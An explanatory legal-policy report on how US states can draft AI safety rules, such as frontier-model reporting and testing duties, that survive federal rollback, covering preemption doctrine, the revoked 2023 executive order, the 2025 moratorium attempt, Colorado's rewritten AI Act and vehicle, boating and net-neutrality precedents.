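# Building AI safety rules that survive rollback by another jurisdiction

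## What a fallback rule is and the legal background it needs

A fallback rule keeps a duty in force in one jurisdiction if another jurisdiction weakens its own rule. This weakening, called rollback, can mean repealing a rule, delaying it, narrowing it or no longer enforcing it. Fallback rules matter most in federal systems, where two levels of government regulate the same companies and the higher one can change its policy after an election. American legislators have used them in vehicle, environmental, labour, health and telecommunications law. In AI safety, the usual case is a state that wants developers of the most capable models to keep testing, reporting on and guarding those models even if the federal government stops requiring it.

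### The 2023 executive order and its revocation

Federal AI policy has already gone through one such rollback. On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a directive to federal agencies with the force of law. Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or planned to develop, "dual-use foundation models", which are broad-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health. Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights (the learned numbers that make a model work), how they protected those weights, and the results of red-team tests, which try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model. Until the federal standards agency, NIST, wrote guidance on such tests, companies had to include any results on biological weapons, software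 vulnerabilities, influence operations and self-replication. Owners of very large computing clusters had to disclose the clusters' location and computing power.

Biden's executive order set a provisional threshold of 10^26 computing operations in training, or 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order has since been revoked, but California, New York and Illinois use the larger figure in their own frontier AI laws.

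The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. Commerce used that power on 26 January 2024 to send a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as building or planning such models. In September it proposed a regulation, published in the Federal Register (2024), that would have made the reports quarterly, each covering the past quarter's activity and plans for the next six months. A company that fell below the threshold would have had to keep filing until it had made seven reports in a row with nothing new in them. Public comment closed on 11 October 2024, and the administration left office without issuing a final rule.

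President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The revocation is one line in the Federal Register (2025), the 59th of 78 items in a list of Biden-era orders and memoranda. Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025), which required agencies to review everything they had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that hindered the new policy.

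The duty to give the government safety-test results ended on the day of the revocation, according to *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order*, a report from IAPP, the privacy professionals' association. A general freeze on unfinished regulations covered the proposed quarterly reporting rule and a companion proposal that would have made cloud providers report foreign customers who trained large models on American hardware. *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next*, published that week by Americans for Responsible Innovation, reported that finished guidance, such as NIST's advice on managing the risks of generative AI, stayed in circulation. The US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, kept working because Commerce had created it under older powers. Sixteen companies had made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration, and the group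 could not tell whether they would keep them.

Nothing that survived required developers to do anything. The Defense Production Act remained in force because a president cannot repeal a statute, but the instruction to use it on AI companies was gone. When the federal government again sought early access to frontier models in June 2026, it made participation voluntary. Under Executive Order 14409, developers may give agencies 30 days to examine a model before other trusted partners receive it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to participate.

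Trump's order would not have affected a state law with the same reporting duties. California's frontier AI law took effect only on 1 January 2026, almost a year too late to prevent a gap in those duties. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the California law with rules elsewhere.

### Why the form of a rule decides how easily it falls

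How quickly a new president can undo a policy depends on how the last one made it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *What Can President Trump “Undo”?*, which draws this point from Congressional Research Service work. An executive order is the easiest to undo, because any president may revoke a predecessor's order alone and at once. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) gives an example. In 1992 George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to tell employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed the order in 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton in 2001, and Barack Obama reversed Bush in 2009.

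An agency regulation is harder to remove than an executive order. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs federal rulemaking, an agency must publish a proposal, take public comments and answer the significant ones before issuing a final rule. To repeal the rule, it must normally repeat this process, and anyone who thinks it failed to do so properly can sue. Executive Order 14179 reflects this difference by requiring agencies to undo earlier actions in ways "consistent with applicable law". If Commerce had finished its reporting rule in time, the revocation alone would not have repealed it.

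It might still have lost much of its force. Under the same order, an agency that could not complete a repeal at once had to grant every available exemption in the meantime. Agencies can also skip the comment process, chiefly through a "good cause" exception for cases where comment would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) cites a Union of Concerned Scientists count that about 31% of final rules issued between 20 January and 31 July 2025 skipped notice and comment. Some of those were presumably routine, such as withdrawals of rules that Congress had already struck down. But the paper also describes substantive changes made this way, many of which took effect before any court could review them. Courts have pushed back in some cases. In 2026 a federal district court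 threw out much of a Justice Department rule on immigration appeals that had skipped prior comment, and the government appealed. The comment process therefore protects a regulation, but less than textbook accounts suggest.

A statute is the most durable form because only Congress can repeal it, by passing another law. But some statutes contain a sunset, a date on which a provision expires unless Congress renews it, and an agency can neglect a statute it has no power to repeal.

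An agency can withdraw voluntary guidance at any time, and a company can ignore it without penalty. Yet NIST's documents survived January 2025 better than the reporting duties did, because nobody had much reason to attack a text that bound no one. Guidance can therefore keep technical knowledge in circulation through a rollback, and a state can later write that knowledge into law, but guidance cannot impose a legal duty.

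### When federal law overrides state law

A president or federal agency cannot repeal a state statute, but Congress can override one. The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", so state law gives way when the two conflict. Lawyers call this preemption, and the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) sorts it into a few types.

In express preemption, the clearest kind, Congress says in a statute that states may not regulate a subject, or may not impose requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones.

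Preemption can also be implied, with no such words in the statute. Field preemption applies where federal regulation is so thorough, or the federal interest so dominant, that courts conclude it leaves no room for state law. Nuclear safety is a standard example. Conflict preemption applies where a company cannot obey both laws, or where the state law is an obstacle to what Congress was trying to achieve. If a federal statute ordered developers to keep incident reports secret while a state ordered them to publish the same reports, no company could obey both, so the state law would be preempted. If Congress instead created one national reporting system so that companies would have a single place to report, a company could easily file a second report with a state, but a court might still find the extra filing an obstacle to Congress's goal.

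Obstacle preemption is a particular problem for fallback rules because they exist to keep what the federal government has dropped, so a company that dislikes one will argue that it frustrates federal policy. Whether that argument succeeds depends on what Congress intended, which the Supreme Court treats as the "ultimate touchstone", and a president's dislike of regulation does not count as congressional intent. Courts have sometimes started from a presumption that Congress did not mean to displace state law, but the Supreme Court has applied it unevenly and no longer uses it in express preemption cases.

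Federal law can also override state law in one direction only. ChangeLab Solutions, a public-health law group, cites the Clean Water Act as an example of a federal floor, under which states may set stricter pollution standards than the federal ones but not weaker ones. A federal ceiling bars stricter state standards. The Duke Sanford School of Public Policy (2022) explains that Congress creates a floor by pairing an express preemption clause with a savings clause, which protects stricter state laws.

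The effect of a rollback depends on whether the federal rule is a floor or a ceiling. Suppose the federal deadline for reporting a serious AI incident is 72 hours and one state's is 24. If the federal rule is a floor, companies in that state must report within 24 hours, even if the federal deadline is later extended to 30 days. If the federal rule is a ceiling, the state deadline has no effect, and the extension gives companies in every state 30 days to report.

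Congress has replaced a state rule with a weaker federal one before. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) describe how Vermont required labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after the law took effect, Obama signed a federal statute that barred state labelling rules and set a far weaker standard. They find that Congress seldom preempts state law without supplying some federal replacement. They add that the Supreme Court does not let Congress simply forbid states to legislate in a field; there must be a federal scheme that regulates private actors. This gives states some reassurance, though the replacement may be as weak as it was in the Vermont case.

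An executive order alone does not displace a state statute. In Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025 (Federal Register, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025), Trump claimed that existing federal regulations already preempt some state AI laws and called for a legislative proposal to preempt others. Sehgal (2026), in *AI Executive Order Presentation*, told Vermont legislators that an order cannot directly preempt a state law but that a federal regulation can. Zhang and colleagues write that preempting the state frontier laws would generally take an act of Congress. These statements are consistent because an agency can issue a preemptive regulation only with power that Congress has given it. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, adds that the order gives the Justice Department no new legal powers and that the government cannot sue states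 under it. To challenge a state law in court, the government must show that the law conflicts with the Constitution or other federal law.

### The kinds of fallback rule

Drafters have five main devices, and the examples here are invented.

A standing parallel law imposes the state's own duty from the start, whatever the federal government does. For example, such a law might read, "A developer shall report every critical safety incident to the attorney general within 72 hours." The duty doesn't depend on an outside event, so there is no dispute over whether a trigger has occurred. The drawback is that the state law duplicates the federal rule for as long as both are in force.

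With a mirrored obligation, the state copies a duty from another jurisdiction's law: "A developer shall file with the state every report that federal regulations required on 1 January 2027." Without that date, called the baseline date, a rollback of the federal duty could also weaken or end the state's copy.

A trigger law is one that the legislature has already passed but that takes effect, changes or ends when a specified outside event occurs. For example, a clause might read, "This chapter takes effect 30 days after the repeal of the federal incident-reporting rule." That clause would not take effect if the federal agency kept the rule but stopped enforcing it. The event can also be something other than a rollback. Connecticut and Maine passed food-labelling laws that would have taken effect once enough other states had passed similar ones.

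Under an equivalence clause, which lawyers also call reciprocity, a state accepts compliance with another jurisdiction's rule in place of its own, but only while the other rule is at least as strict. For example, a clause might say, "A federal report satisfies this section while the federal deadline is 72 hours or less." Companies avoid filing twice, and the state duty returns if the other rule is weakened or repealed. Someone has to judge whether the other rule is still strict enough, a problem that California, New York and Illinois have had to face in their frontier AI laws.

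The last device is a binding agreement that a company makes in a contract or legal settlement. It might say, "For five years the company shall give state testers each new model 30 days before release, whatever federal law requires." The agreement binds only the company that signed it, and only for its term. It is still much stronger than the voluntary commitments of the Biden years, because the state can sue over a breach. Working company by company can leave some frontier developers uncovered, as NIST's earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did.

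One statute can combine several of these. A standing duty pairs naturally with an equivalence clause, which removes most of the duplication.

### The order of the drafter's work

The drafter begins by listing the threats, because they call for different clauses. A state statute is enough if a president revokes an order. A trigger tied to repeal does not work if an agency quietly stops enforcing a rule, because nothing has been repealed. If Congress enacts a ceiling, the state's only protection may be getting a savings clause into the federal bill. It also makes sense to find out early which subjects remain open to the state, because careful wording cannot save a clause that federal law validly preempts.

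Choosing a device and writing the clause is worthwhile only after that. The drafter then has to find an enforcer and the money to fund it. Under Biden's order, companies sent their reports to a Commerce Department bureau that had staff and the legal power to demand answers. A state that copies the reporting duty does not get a comparable agency with it. The last step is to estimate the cost, both to the state and to companies that must comply with several versions of one rule. If the cost is high, the drafter may revise the clause, perhaps to accept federal reports for as long as they remain good enough.

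## Listing the ways an AI safety rule can be weakened from outside

Trump withdrew Biden's reporting duties but could not withdraw state laws, so since 2025 his administration and its allies in Congress have looked for other ways to stop states from regulating AI. They have proposed statutes, joined lawsuits, threatened to withhold grants and lobbied state legislators. By the end of November 2026, none of these efforts had produced a federal statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026). Several states still weakened their laws or bills.

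### The 2025 moratorium

In June 2025, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, tried to add a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Andy Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, recounts the attempt in a commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF 2026).

Cruz was using budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority but limits it to matters of federal spending and revenue. He therefore tied the moratorium to money from the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment program (BEAD), which pays for internet connections in places that lack them. States that took the money would have had to stop regulating AI and automated decision systems for ten years.

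Senators disagreed about how much money was at risk. The clause added $500 million to the $42.45 billion program, an increase of 1.2%. Senator Maria Cantwell argued in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that it would also let the federal government take back money already committed to states and attach the moratorium when it committed the money again. Cruz said the conditions would apply only to the new funds. Cantwell opposed the clause and had reason to read it broadly. The clause never became law, so neither reading was tested.

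If the moratorium had passed, it would have had the force of a federal statute, which nothing tried since has had. It would also have defeated most fallback rules, because trigger laws and mirrored obligations are themselves state AI laws, which states could not have enforced. A binding agreement with a developer might have survived, since a state would enforce it under ordinary contract law, but that would depend on the wording of the ban. A drafter could also write state duties so that they resume as soon as a ban ends, without a new vote.

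Forty state attorneys general, including Colorado's, opposed the moratorium, while Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, supported it, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). Republicans in Congress tried again that November, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. That attempt produced no statute either, and Trump signed his executive order a few weeks later.

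The 99 to 1 vote rejected Cruz's clause, which offered no federal rule in place of the state ones, so it doesn't show opposition to preemption in general. Members of both parties have since proposed federal standards that would displace some state law.

### Executive Order 14365

An executive order cannot displace a state law, so in Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, Trump told agencies to use their existing powers against state AI laws. Most of the steps he ordered were due by 11 March 2026.

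The order gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court, and gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. The list must include laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs and laws that may force developers to disclose information in violation of the Constitution, including the First Amendment. The disclosure criterion matters most for AI safety because the state frontier laws rely heavily on published safety plans and incident reports.

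Only the Justice Department met its deadline, setting up the task force on 9 January. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported in late April that Commerce had produced neither its list nor its rules on broadband money, and that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, had not issued its required policy statement. Jung's commentary reported the same gaps on 22 June. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state laws, but it did not have to start until 90 days after Commerce published its list.

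The task force began with lawsuits that a company had already brought. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a suit against Colorado by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In August it filed in support of xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools, which use AI to make fake nude images of people, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026). Neither state's law deals with the catastrophic risks of frontier models.

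Jung supports federal preemption but considers litigation a poor way to get it. Each suit reaches only one law, the plaintiff has to prove that law unconstitutional, and the Justice Department has a harder time when no private company sues alongside it. These limits help a state whose neighbours impose the same duties, because a judgment against one state's law does not strike down another's. The protection is weaker if every state has copied the same wording, because the laws then share any constitutional flaw.

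The order would bar states on Commerce's list, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", from BEAD's "non-deployment" funds, the money left over after states have paid for building networks. It also has agencies consider whether to require states receiving other discretionary grants not to pass a conflicting AI law or, if they already have one, to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it during the grant.

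About $20 billion was at stake in the broadband program alone. The Commerce Department was due to issue guidance on the money in March but delayed it. On 30 June, Arielle Roth, who heads the Commerce agency that runs the program, told a House subcommittee she had made "no final decision" on the AI condition (Roll Call, *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold*, 2026). Representative Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, objected that Congress had never made broadband funding depend on whether a state regulates AI.

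In early September, the NTIA said it would spend some of the remaining BEAD money on homes and businesses that earlier rounds had missed, but that further guidance was not coming right away (Neenan, 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*). At the end of the month, a bipartisan group of six senators was still asking for the guidance (Keith, 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*). The delay affected states with and without AI laws.

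California's experience with the same program shows what a funding condition can do once an agency imposes it. In November 2026 the state accepted $1.4 billion to build networks, although consumer advocates and telecom lawyers had urged it to refuse. They feared the conditions would nullify its net neutrality law, which stops internet providers from blocking or slowing particular traffic. *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* (Dayen, 2026) had reported that accepting the money would prevent the state from enforcing its internet rules for 14 years. The state said it still wanted to enforce the net neutrality law, according to *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (Neenan, 2026).

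The dispute is not about AI, but the law at risk is a fallback rule. California passed its net neutrality law in 2018 after the federal government repealed its own rules. A state law can survive a federal repeal and still go unenforced because the state agreed not to use it in return for a grant.

**The agency statement.** On 1 July 2026 the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement. On the FTC's theory, federal law impliedly preempts a law like Colorado's AI Act "to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". EPIC replied in its comments that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement gives an agency's view of the law and does not bind courts, so a state can keep enforcing its statute until a judge agrees with the agency. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, pointed out that Colorado had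 already repealed the law at the centre of the proposal.

### The March 2026 framework

On 20 March 2026 the White House published its recommendations for a federal AI statute. It asked Congress to set a "minimally burdensome national standard" and to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". Axios described the document as four pages long and closer to a list of priorities than a plan.

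The framework has no legal force. Investors and the tech industry praised it, while state lawmakers criticised it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026). Jung sees it as a shift in strategy from the agencies to Congress. Several bills followed, including a bipartisan House draft that would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

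For a state drafter the framework is mainly a warning to seek a savings clause while Congress is still choosing its words.

### Pressure on state legislators

The White House also went directly to state legislators, an approach that has no legal force. The best account is MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*, an update from a firm that tracks state legislation.

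In Tennessee, a bill from Republican state senator Ken Yager (SB 2171) would have regulated both large frontier models and companion chatbots. Yager promoted it to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 24 March. Two weeks later, before another committee, he supported an amendment that removed the frontier model provisions. MultiState attributes the change to White House intervention. The chatbot provisions were safer because the order's plan for federal legislation exempts child safety laws from preemption.

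Opponents of a broad AI liability bill in Missouri warned that it could cost the state $900 million in federal broadband money. Frontier model bills in Utah, Nebraska and Florida stalled or changed after federal pressure, though MultiState gives no dollar figures for those states.

The Missouri warning rested on an unissued Commerce notice that would make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible. Commerce had also not said which laws were onerous. Legislators had to weigh the bill against a loss that might never come, and that uncertainty gave them a reason to wait. It is hard to say how many of these bills would have passed without the pressure, since most bills in any legislature fail.

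Illinois lawmakers went ahead and passed their frontier AI bill almost unanimously, with Republican support. Its sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, told the Associated Press that the state was "pretty independent". The same story, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), cites a finding by the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, that state legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025. The order seems to have had little effect on the number of bills and more on their content, especially in states where the president's party holds power.

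A fallback rule cannot help a state that fails to pass it. An attorney general who already has the power to settle with a company may still be able to obtain a binding agreement without new legislation.

### Colorado's retreat from its own law

In May 2024 Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI statute in the United States, the Colorado AI Act, but later gave up most of it. The act covered "high-risk" systems that help decide who gets a job, a home, a loan, insurance, health care or a place in education. It required developers of these systems and organisations that use them to run risk management programs, assess the systems' impact and take active steps to prevent them from discriminating against protected groups. The act is a consumer protection law and barely addresses catastrophic risk, but it is the fullest example so far of outside pressure weakening a state AI statute.

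The act never took effect. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reports that the start date was extended twice and that industry feedback was generally negative. By spring 2026, the start date was 30 June. Trump had singled out the act in his December order, claiming that its ban on discrimination might force AI models to produce false results.

On 9 April xAI sued, arguing that the act violated the First Amendment and the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. About two weeks later the Justice Department joined the case, and on the same day Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, agreed to pause enforcement. On 27 April a federal magistrate judge blocked the state from enforcing the act, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux*. Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May.

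Jung calls this the task force's first legal victory, and in effect it was. But Colorado had already agreed to the pause, and it rewrote the law before any court had decided whether it was constitutional. The federal government therefore got most of what it wanted without a precedent it could use against other states.

Colorado's new law is much narrower. It applies to automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers, and it requires transparency, documentation and certain consumer rights, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains. The duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination is gone, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). EPIC complained that the rewrite removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

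Even the narrower law may start later than its official date of 1 January 2027. LawFuel, a legal news site, reports that the state agreed to pause enforcement of this law too, although xAI had not yet challenged it. xAI has 28 days after the state finishes its implementing rules to ask for an injunction, and the pause lasts until 14 days after the court rules on that request.

Federal pressure certainly contributed to the rewrite, since the lawsuit and the Justice Department's support for it came weeks earlier. But the governor had favoured a national moratorium the year before, businesses disliked the act, and legislators had begun postponing it long before xAI sued. The delays mattered a good deal because no company had yet built its compliance around the act and no consumer had yet used a right under it, so few people had anything to lose from its repeal. New York's legislature also amended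 its frontier AI law before it took effect.

A state legislature can always repeal a statute it has passed, along with any fallback clause in it. Protection against repeal therefore has to be in another state's law or in an agreement that a company has already signed. Colorado's case also suggests the more modest precaution of bringing the core duties into force early, even if the harder ones have to wait.

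### The case for one national rule and the case for state action

Supporters of a single national rule first cite the cost of complying with many. The December order describes a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" that is hardest on start-ups. It adds that some states push ideological bias into AI models and that some regulate conducts beyond their own borders. The objection about borders has some merit, because a company usually offers one model nationwide, so a strict state's law can end up affecting people in other states who never voted for its legislature.

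In a letter to Commerce from the office of Rep. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, the signatories warn that conflicting state rules could cede future growth and AI leadership to the Chinese Communist Party. They also argue that generally applicable laws already protect consumers from many of the risks.

Supporters of state action argue that because Congress has not passed a federal rule, stopping the states would leave developers with few binding duties. ABC News reported that members of both parties, along with civil liberties and consumer groups, criticized Trump's order because they worried that a ban on state regulation would benefit companies that face little or no oversight. Alan Butler, EPIC's president, wrote that Trump "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". Butler and Jung disagree about the goal, but both think Congress would have to act.

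The patchwork argument is stronger against some laws than others. Colorado's original act applied to a wide range of businesses that used AI to make decisions, and fifty versions of it would have been a real burden. The frontier laws put their heaviest duties on large frontier developers, which by definition had over $500 million in revenue the previous year, so those duties affect few start-ups. The frontier laws also overlap, since Illinois built on the California and New York laws, though it added a requirement for independent audits.

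Much of the disagreement is about what would replace the state laws. A national statute with serious testing and reporting duties would answer most of the states' concerns and cover the states that have done nothing. The moratorium included no such duties. In the order, Trump told agencies to act against state laws "until such a national standard exists", so the state rules would go before a federal one existed, if it ever did. The best arguments for a single rule do not really support removing the state rules first.

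### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks the new Congress could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. A simple ban on state AI laws now looks very unlikely to pass. The bill Broadband Breakfast calls the leading one is moving towards a federal floor.

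The executive branch can still weaken state rules. Trump can veto bills until his term ends in January 2029. The Justice Department can keep joining lawsuits, the FTC can finish its statement, and Commerce still controls the unspent broadband money. No court had ruled on the FTC's theory of preemption by late November. A state drafting a fallback rule in early 2027 therefore faces less risk from Congress than it did a year earlier, but about the same risk from the agencies.

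A state's own law cannot protect a rule against some of these threats, so the protection has to come from Congress, another state or a contract.

| Threat | Fallback rules that can answer it | Fallback rules that cannot |
|---|---|---|
| The federal government repeals its own rule, as in January 2025 | Standing parallel law; mirrored obligation with a baseline date; trigger law; equivalence clause with a state duty behind it | Mirrored obligation that follows the current federal text |
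| A federal agency keeps its rule but stops enforcing it | Standing parallel law; mirrored obligation that the state enforces itself | Trigger law tied only to repeal; equivalence clause that compares only the written rules |
| Congress bars states from enforcing AI laws, as the 2025 moratorium would have done | Binding agreement, if the ban spares contracts; a clause that restarts state duties when the ban ends | Standing parallel law, mirrored obligation and trigger law, for as long as the ban lasts |
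| Congress sets a federal ceiling, the aim of the March 2026 framework | A savings clause or conditional preemption in the federal statute itself | Any state law on the subject that Congress has preempted |
| The Justice Department or a company sues over a state law | The same duty in several states; a narrower duty that takes effect if a court blocks the main one; binding agreement | Copies that share the same constitutional flaw |
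| A federal agency claims that existing law preempts the state's, as in the FTC's proposal | Standing parallel law, unless a court accepts the claim; equivalence clause, which leaves less to conflict | Any state duty that conflicts with a valid federal regulation |
| A federal grant requires the state not to enforce its law | Standing parallel law in a state that declines the money | Any duty that the state has agreed not to enforce |
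| The White House presses legislators to drop a bill | Laws already in force in other states; binding agreement under an attorney general's existing powers | Any device that still needs a vote |
| The state weakens its own law, as Colorado did | Laws in other states; binding agreement, until it expires | Any device in the state's own statutes |

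## Checking that the state will still have the power to act

A fallback rule works only if the state may lawfully fill the gap that a federal rollback leaves. It usually may, because preemption comes from federal law, and a repealed federal rule leaves little for a state law to conflict with. But a state can still be preempted if a federal agency keeps its power over a subject and decides that nobody should regulate it. A state can also be preempted if Congress has given the whole subject to a federal body, even while that body does nothing.

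A drafter has to read the federal statute to see what triggers preemption, find out why the federal rule is no longer in force, and check whether the agency that dropped it could reinstate it. Courts have answered these questions differently for truck brakes, boat propellers, internet service and union disputes.

### When no federal standard is in force

The federal vehicle safety statute has the wording most helpful to a state. The preemption provision in the U.S. Code's *Relationship to other laws* applies "when a motor vehicle safety standard is in effect". During that time, a state may set its own standard for an aspect of performance the federal standard covers only if the two are identical. A state can therefore copy a federal standard into its own law and enforce the copy while both exist, and nothing in the section requires it to drop the copy if the federal standard lapses. A state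 may also require higher performance from vehicles it buys for its own use.

The U.S. Supreme Court decided *Freightliner Corp. v. Myrick* (1995) on the words "in effect". In two accidents in Georgia, tractor-trailers without antilock brakes jackknifed into oncoming traffic. One accident left Ben Myrick paraplegic and brain-damaged, and the other killed Grace Lindsey. The plaintiffs sued under state law, claiming that the manufacturers were negligent in building the trucks without antilock brakes. The manufacturers replied that a federal rule, Standard 121, displaced these claims.

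Standard 121, from the early 1970s, set stopping distances so short that trucks needed antilock brakes to meet them. A federal appeals court suspended that requirement in 1978 because the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had not considered how often the new brakes failed in use. NHTSA left the text in the Code of Federal Regulations so that it could easily reinstate it, but nobody had to comply with it in the meantime.

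The manufacturers argued that the absence of regulation was itself a kind of regulation. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the Court, rejected this because NHTSA had never decided that trucks should be free of all rules on stopping distance. It had no standard in force because it had lost a case over its evidence. Thomas also found no implied conflict, since there was no federal standard for state law to conflict with. Until a federal standard came back, states could set their own.

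A state can lose that freedom when the federal agency acts again. NHTSA later required antilock brakes on new truck tractors from 1997, and any state standard for the same aspect of performance then had to match the federal one.

In *Myrick* a court had removed the federal standard, but in *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002) the agency itself had decided not to regulate. Jeanne Sprietsma died in 1995 when she fell from a ski boat and its propeller struck her. Her husband sued the maker of the motor, arguing that it should have had a propeller guard. The Coast Guard had considered requiring guards, and an advisory group studied the question for 18 months. The group found that guards might prevent cuts but cause more blunt injuries, and that no single design would fit every boat. In 1990 the Coast Guard accepted the group's advice to take no action.

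The Illinois Supreme Court treated this as a federal ruling that no such requirement was appropriate. The US Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. According to the opinion, which FindLaw publishes, the Coast Guard had concluded only that the accident data did not meet the strict criteria for a federal rule. It had not decided that states should stay out.

A federal agency that does take that step can block the states. Two years earlier, in *Geier v. American Honda*, the Court had considered a federal standard that required manufacturers to put airbags or other automatic restraints in some but not all 1987 cars. The Department of Transportation wanted a mix of safety devices and a gradual phase-in. According to a case summary in the George W. Bush Library, a state-law duty to install airbags would have been an obstacle to that plan, so federal law preempted it. The department had deliberately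 written that flexibility into a binding standard, whereas the Coast Guard had left the law as it was.

*Sprietsma* protects lawsuits for damages better than it protects state statutes. The federal boat safety act bars any state equipment rule that "is not identical to a regulation" issued under the act, without requiring that a federal regulation be in effect. The Secretary of Transportation assumed in 1971 that this would override state boating rules even where no federal rule existed, and exempted all of them the day after the president signed the act. The Supreme Court acknowledged that the act might bar all state statutes and regulations in the field while still allowing ordinary injury claims. If Congress used the boat act's wording in an AI law, a state might need a federal exemption to keep its own rule after the matching federal rule lapsed, but it would not need one under the vehicle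 statute's wording.

Neither decision has lost its authority. Syfert's *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* lists later citations of the case, including a 2017 appeals court decision that relied on it and a Pennsylvania trial court decision from the same year that distinguished it. The Pennsylvania case concerned an aircraft engine, and the judge thought aviation was different because federal law requires it to be regulated far more comprehensively. An appeals court reversed that ruling in 2018.

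### When the federal government deregulates on purpose

A federal administration that deregulates usually wants the states to deregulate too. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) tried to make them do so when it repealed its net neutrality rules, and the resulting litigation is the closest precedent for a state re-enacting rules that a federal agency has just repealed.

The FCC's power over internet providers depends on how it classifies them. It can regulate a "telecommunications service" heavily, as it does telephone companies, but has little power over an "information service". In 2015 it put broadband in the first category and banned providers from blocking or slowing traffic or charging for priority. In 2018, under Trump, it moved broadband to the second category and repealed the bans. It also issued a "Preemption Directive", which barred states from imposing any rule it had repealed.

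*Ray v. Atlantic Richfield* (1978) gave internet providers a strong precedent for the directive. The Supreme Court held that Washington State could not ban large oil tankers from Puget Sound because the Secretary of Transportation had the power to ban them and had chosen not to. In *Myrick* the Court distinguished *Ray*, reasoning that Congress had wanted one federal decision-maker for tankers.

In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld most of the FCC's order, including the reclassification of broadband and what Justia's *Mozilla Corp. v. FCC* (2019) summarises as a "light-touch" approach, but it struck down the directive blocking state rules. The law firm Wiley's *Federal Appeals Court Upholds Internet Reclassification Remands Specific Issues to FCC* quotes the majority as saying that the FCC could not "categorically abolish all fifty States' statutorily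 conferred authority" over communications inside their borders. By reclassifying broadband, the FCC had given up its power to impose net neutrality, and with it the power to stop the states from doing so.

Judge Stephen Williams dissented on this point. The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy quotes his complaint that under the majority's approach "the most draconian state policy trumps all else". His complaint has some merit, because after a judge allowed California to enforce its net neutrality law in 2021, AT&T changed its practice nationwide and stopped favouring its own video services.

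California's law, SB 822, essentially restored the FCC's 2015 rules for customers in the state. Trade associations sued, conceding that the FCC now lacked power to impose net neutrality but arguing that the state law conflicted with the policy behind the repeal. In *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022), the Ninth Circuit rejected this argument, holding that "only the invocation of federal regulatory authority can preempt state regulatory authority". It relied on a 1986 Supreme Court case from Louisiana in which the FCC had tried to override state telephone regulators on a matter Congress had left to the states. If an agency's policy preferences were enough to preempt state law, the agency could give itself power that Congress had withheld.

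The judges did leave room for an agency with limited powers to preempt some state rules. In 1994 the same court had let the FCC override state rules that would have prevented telephone companies from using an arrangement the FCC had lawfully permitted. That exception did not help the providers in 2022, because the FCC had adopted no measure that California's law would have frustrated.

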